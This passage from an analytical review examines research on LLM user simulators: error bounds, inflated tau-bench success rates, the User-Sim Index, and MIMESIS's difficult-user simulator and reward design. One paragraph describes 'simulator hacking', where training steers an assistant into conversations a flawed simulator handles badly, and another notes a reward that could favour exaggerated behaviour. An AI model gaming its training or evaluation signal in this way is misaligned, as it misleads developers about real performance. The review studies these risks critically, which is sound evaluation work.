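An early error counts more because it changes the history for every later turn. If a simulated user accepts a bad edit that a person would have rejected, the rest of the conversation builds on that edit. When $\delta$ is the same in every turn, the sum over $H$ turns is $\delta H(H+1)/2$. This gives $15\delta$ for five turns and $55\delta$ for ten, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by about 3.7. Wang and colleagues describe this growth as quadratic compounding of the mismatch.

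However, this is an upper limit, and the actual error can be smaller because errors in different turns can cancel out. The difference in total reward can never exceed $2HR_{\max}$. With $\delta = 0.2$, which corresponds to one reply in ten being different, the bound reaches that maximum at 19 turns, so it is uninformative for longer conversations.

The quadratic growth also depends on adding up a reward for every turn. If only the final turn earns a reward, the same reasoning gives a limit of $R_{\max}$ times the sum of the $\delta_i$, which grows in proportion to the number of turns. The paper's experiments reward only the final turn, so they don't test the quadratic claim.

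The theorem also assumes a fixed assistant when it compares real and simulated users, and this assumption matters more for simulator hacking. $\delta_i$ depends on which conversations the assistant gets into, and training can lead it into ones that the simulator handles badly. A simulator that closely matched people when they talked to last year's assistant could therefore match them poorly with this year's. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* acknowledges this difficulty, and one remedy it suggests is to retrain the simulator as the assistant changes.

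Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to edit documents and tutor students in mathematics. They scored editing with BLEU, which measures how much wording the final document shares with the target. Training with a prompted simulator lowered the model's score from 32.2 to 26.1 and increased its average output from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. Training with a simulator they had fine-tuned first raised the score to 34.6. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 89.3% with the prompted simulator and to 91.5% with the fine-tuned one, but the difference between these two results was smaller than the variation between runs.

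The fall in the editing score is good evidence that training with a bad simulator can leave an assistant worse than no training. It is much weaker evidence for the value of human data, because although the paper describes aligning the simulator with people, the fine-tuning examples came from a 235-billion-parameter model that played a user with access to the correct answer. The smaller effect in mathematics fits the WildBench results, where the choice of simulator made no significant difference to mathematics or coding. A correct answer in these tasks depends less on how the user behaves, so an unrealistic user probably does less harm.

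### How cooperative users inflate test scores

A bad simulator can mislead a developer even when it is used only for testing. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, a GPT-5.2 agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but it completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

This is probably because simulated customers do part of the agent's work. A person might ask for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulator gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date straight away, so the agent never has to ask for them. Simulated customers also push back less when the agent makes a mistake, whereas a real customer might call a fee ridiculous and ask why the agent can't waive it.

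An unrealistic simulator can change how agents rank if it inflates some agents' scores more than others. Suppose agent A succeeds in 80% of conversations when the customer gives full details at the start and 50% when the customer doesn't, while agent B succeeds in 75% and 65%. A scores higher, 77% to 74%, with simulated customers who give full details 90% of the time, but B scores higher, 69% to 62%, with real customers who do so 40% of the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

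They also combine their measurements into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six components. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how the user gives information, clarification, and reactions to errors. For each feature with simulator value $M$ and human value $H$, the score is

$$\text{Dice} = 100\cdot\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o is polite in 49.0% of turns, against 15.3% for people, which gives it a score of 47.6. A simulator that was polite in only 4.8% of turns would score about the same, because the score falls whether a simulator is more or less polite than people. The measure compares only average rates, not how they vary between customers.

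The fifth component compares task outcomes. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and, for each level, measure the absolute gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users. They then average the gaps, weighting each level by its number of tasks. The sixth component compares the ratings users give the agent after the conversation. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, against 92.7 for people.

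Excessive politeness and inflated success don't always occur together. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, but its average gap in success rates was 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a more human style, at 47.3, but a much larger gap of 17.2 points. Correcting a simulator's politeness therefore doesn't ensure that its tasks are as difficult as real ones.

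Unrealistic simulators can also lower an agent's success rate. The four simulators that developers had specially trained for human-like behaviour all brought the agent's success rate below its rate with human users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following complicated role instructions. One of them, UserLM-8b, sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent, which makes a task harder in a way that no real customer would. Fine-tuning on WildChat, the basic recipe behind UserLM-8b, also produced the best training partner for writing assistants. A simulator can evidently be good for open-ended conversation but poor at playing a customer with a detailed task.

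In *MIMESIS*, Phan and colleagues report an even larger inflation. Their GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4% of τ-bench conversations when three leading commercial models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when people did. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the human figure in *MIMESIS* came from Zhou's data, part of the gap could be due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

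Simulators also rate the agent too generously. On the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, more than half the range of the scale. It also overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again, though it slightly underestimated task completion. People often disagreed with the database check too. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The check allows a fair comparison between simulated and real customers, but a success rate of 63.6% doesn't mean that 63.6% of customers were satisfied.

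### When developers want difficult users

Simulated users are sometimes made unrealistic on purpose. Someone testing an assistant before release may want far more rude, confused or stubborn customers than it will normally meet, because failures with them are rare and damaging. If only 3% of turns were furious, the human share in the frustration example, most of the test would be easy conversations. Unusual users could also be useful in training. The higher temperature in *LOGIGEN* and the personas in the utility study both made the simulated users more varied and improved results with unfamiliar users.

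This is a good objection to requiring every set of simulated users to match the population, but it doesn't justify a simulator that is extreme because of its training objective. In a stress test, the developer gets extreme behaviour by setting a condition, such as "this customer refuses to answer questions", and can choose how often to set it. When the extreme behaviour comes from training on a monotone frustration score, every customer is furious whatever the condition, and the developer can't turn it off.

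Suppose an agent succeeds with 80% of ordinary customers and 40% of difficult ones. In a stress test with two difficult customers for every ordinary one, it succeeds 53% of the time. If one real customer in five is difficult, the developer can reweight the two groups and estimate a success rate of 72%. If the simulator can only produce furious customers, the developer can't make this estimate, because the test doesn't measure how the agent does with ordinary ones.

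The calculation also requires each simulated group to behave like its real counterpart. A simulated impatient customer should be as impatient as a real one, and at similar moments. Prompts often fail to achieve this. Phan and colleagues cite earlier work, *RealUserSim*, which found that hand-written directives exaggerate behaviour, and that the exaggeration depends on the underlying model.

*MIMESIS* makes the conditions part of the simulator's training. GPT-5.6 assigned 862 labels for difficult behaviour across 2,155 real conversations, and the researchers consolidated the labels into 13 types. In one, the user judges an answer by a standard he never mentioned. In another, he leaves out a detail and then blames the assistant for not guessing it. Two thirds of the training conversations have one of these behaviours as their condition, and the rest are neutral. Difficult behaviour is deliberately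 more common than in the original conversations, of which at most 40% had a label.

A GPT-5.5 judge scores the display of the behaviour ($e$), its timing ($p$), naturalness ($n$) and consistency with the facts of the case ($c$), and the reward is

$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

The factual requirements keep the difficulty fair. For example, a customer can withhold only information he has, so a good agent still has a chance of getting it.

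The neutral cases train the simulator to leave the behaviours out, but within a condition the reward still favours a stronger display. If each score runs from 0 to 1, going from a moderate display ($e = 0.5$) to a full one raises the reward as much as going from completely unnatural to completely natural. With no KL penalty, preventing exaggeration depends largely on how well the judge recognises it.

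The requested behaviours don't seem to have spread to ordinary customers. On τ-bench, the 9-billion-parameter simulator's reactions to errors scored 92.5 for similarity to people, against 93.5 between groups of people. Success rates with the simulator differed from those with people by an average of 6.9 percentage points, less than the 8.1 between groups of people. Its communication style was much less human, scoring 51.8 against 87.4. Phan and colleagues don't report how simulated and real customers compare within each condition, for example when both are impatient. An exaggeration caused by the reward would be easiest to see in that comparison.

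They then froze the simulator, trained agents against it in multi-turn tasks, and tested them in eight environments with nine other simulators. Agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user averaged 26.1, while those trained with *MIMESIS* averaged 29.5 and scored higher with every test user. The average rose to 31.1 when a coaching model also used the simulator's private thoughts and next message to write advice on each of the agent's replies. During training, a copy of the agent that could see this advice rescored the reply, and the agent learned more from the words that the advice made more likely.

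The improvement may not come from the 13 behaviours, because *MIMESIS*, unlike GPT-5.5, was also trained on millions of human messages. No people tested the agents. Nine unfamiliar simulators are a much better test than the training simulator alone, but success with them may not carry over to people. In the utility study, the assistant trained on the plain role-player scored 73.0 with a fine-tuned simulator that none of the assistants had trained with, compared with 61.1 for the untrained assistant, but people still didn't prefer it.
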